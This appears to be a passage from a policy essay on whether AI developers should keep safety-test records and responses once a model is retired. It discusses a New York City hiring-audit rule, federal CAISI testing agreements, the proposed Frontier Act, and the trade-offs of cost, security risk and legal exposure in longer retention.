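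The rule is based on the assumption that a tool stays roughly the same for a year, which Facchini's repeated tests give reason to doubt. Suppose an auditor examines a tool built on GPT-4.1 on 1 December 2026. OpenAI shuts down that model on 14 January 2027, and the vendor moves the tool to GPT-6 Luna. If the city treats it as the same tool, the employer can rely on the December audit for another ten and a half months, although the auditor never tested the new model.

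If the employer instead stops using the tool on 14 January, it must leave the summary online for at least six months (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023, *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*). A rejected applicant who complains in August might find it removed. An employer that keeps using the tool has to post only its most recent audit, so next year's summary can replace the one that described GPT-4.1. In either case, the audit rule doesn't require OpenAI, the vendor or the employer to keep GPT-4.1 running for the applicant.

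### Federal testing agreements and proposals

No known federal law in force requires developers to keep frontier models or their safety-test records. The federal government tests some models by agreement. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, made new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024, which it has since renegotiated.

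The new agreements allow testing before and after release. Developers may also provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains. CAISI may therefore have some of the best evidence about models that are later retired. But giving access for testing does not commit a developer to preserving the model, and no public term is known to require either side to keep the responses for a set period.

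Members of Congress have proposed broader rules in *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan), which would define any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. The three states count such access only if it results in death or injury. The bill creates no duties unless it is enacted. Developers could eventually follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state ones, because all three states allow them to meet incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard, though Illinois would accept one only if it also required independent audits.

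Ordinary federal litigation rules already require a party to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. That duty would protect the 1,000 responses if someone threatened to sue before the developer deleted them. It wouldn't help in the chemical attack example if nobody connected the model with the attack until 2033.

### The argument over longer retention

Developers have three main objections to keeping more. For text, cost is the weakest, since storing the 1,000-request test for ten years would cost about a cent. Keeping software that can still run the model, or complete test environments for agents, would cost far more, so legislators might reasonably exclude both from a general duty.

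A better objection is that keeping the records creates a security risk. These laws concern catastrophic risks, so the records would include a model's most dangerous answers about weapons and cyberattacks, and could attract thieves for years. Developers already have to guard model weights, which could produce the same answers and many more. But if a company deletes the weights when it retires a model, keeping the records would prolong a risk that would otherwise end.

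Stored responses can also hurt a developer in court. The families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o could cite a test in which the model encouraged a distressed user as evidence that the company knew of the problem. If developers had to keep every result, some might run fewer tests or avoid the ones most likely to go badly. That would be a loss, because finding a failure before release is more useful than keeping a good record of the harm it caused.

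The case for keeping the responses is that the existing laws are hard to enforce without them. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer reports a figure of 3% and an attorney general suspects the true figure was 10%, the responses are the most direct evidence. An honest developer needs them too, because it can defend a wrong statement by showing that it made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

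In the memo for New York's pending audit bill, the sponsor writes that companies must follow their safety plans, but the state has no way to verify that they do, and competition gives them a reason to cut corners. An annual audit would help, but an auditor can examine only what the developer still has.

The clause New York dropped would have covered only tests used in assessments that the law or the developer's own safety protocol required. Staff could have run other tests without having to keep the results for years, which partly addresses the worry that a retention rule would discourage testing.
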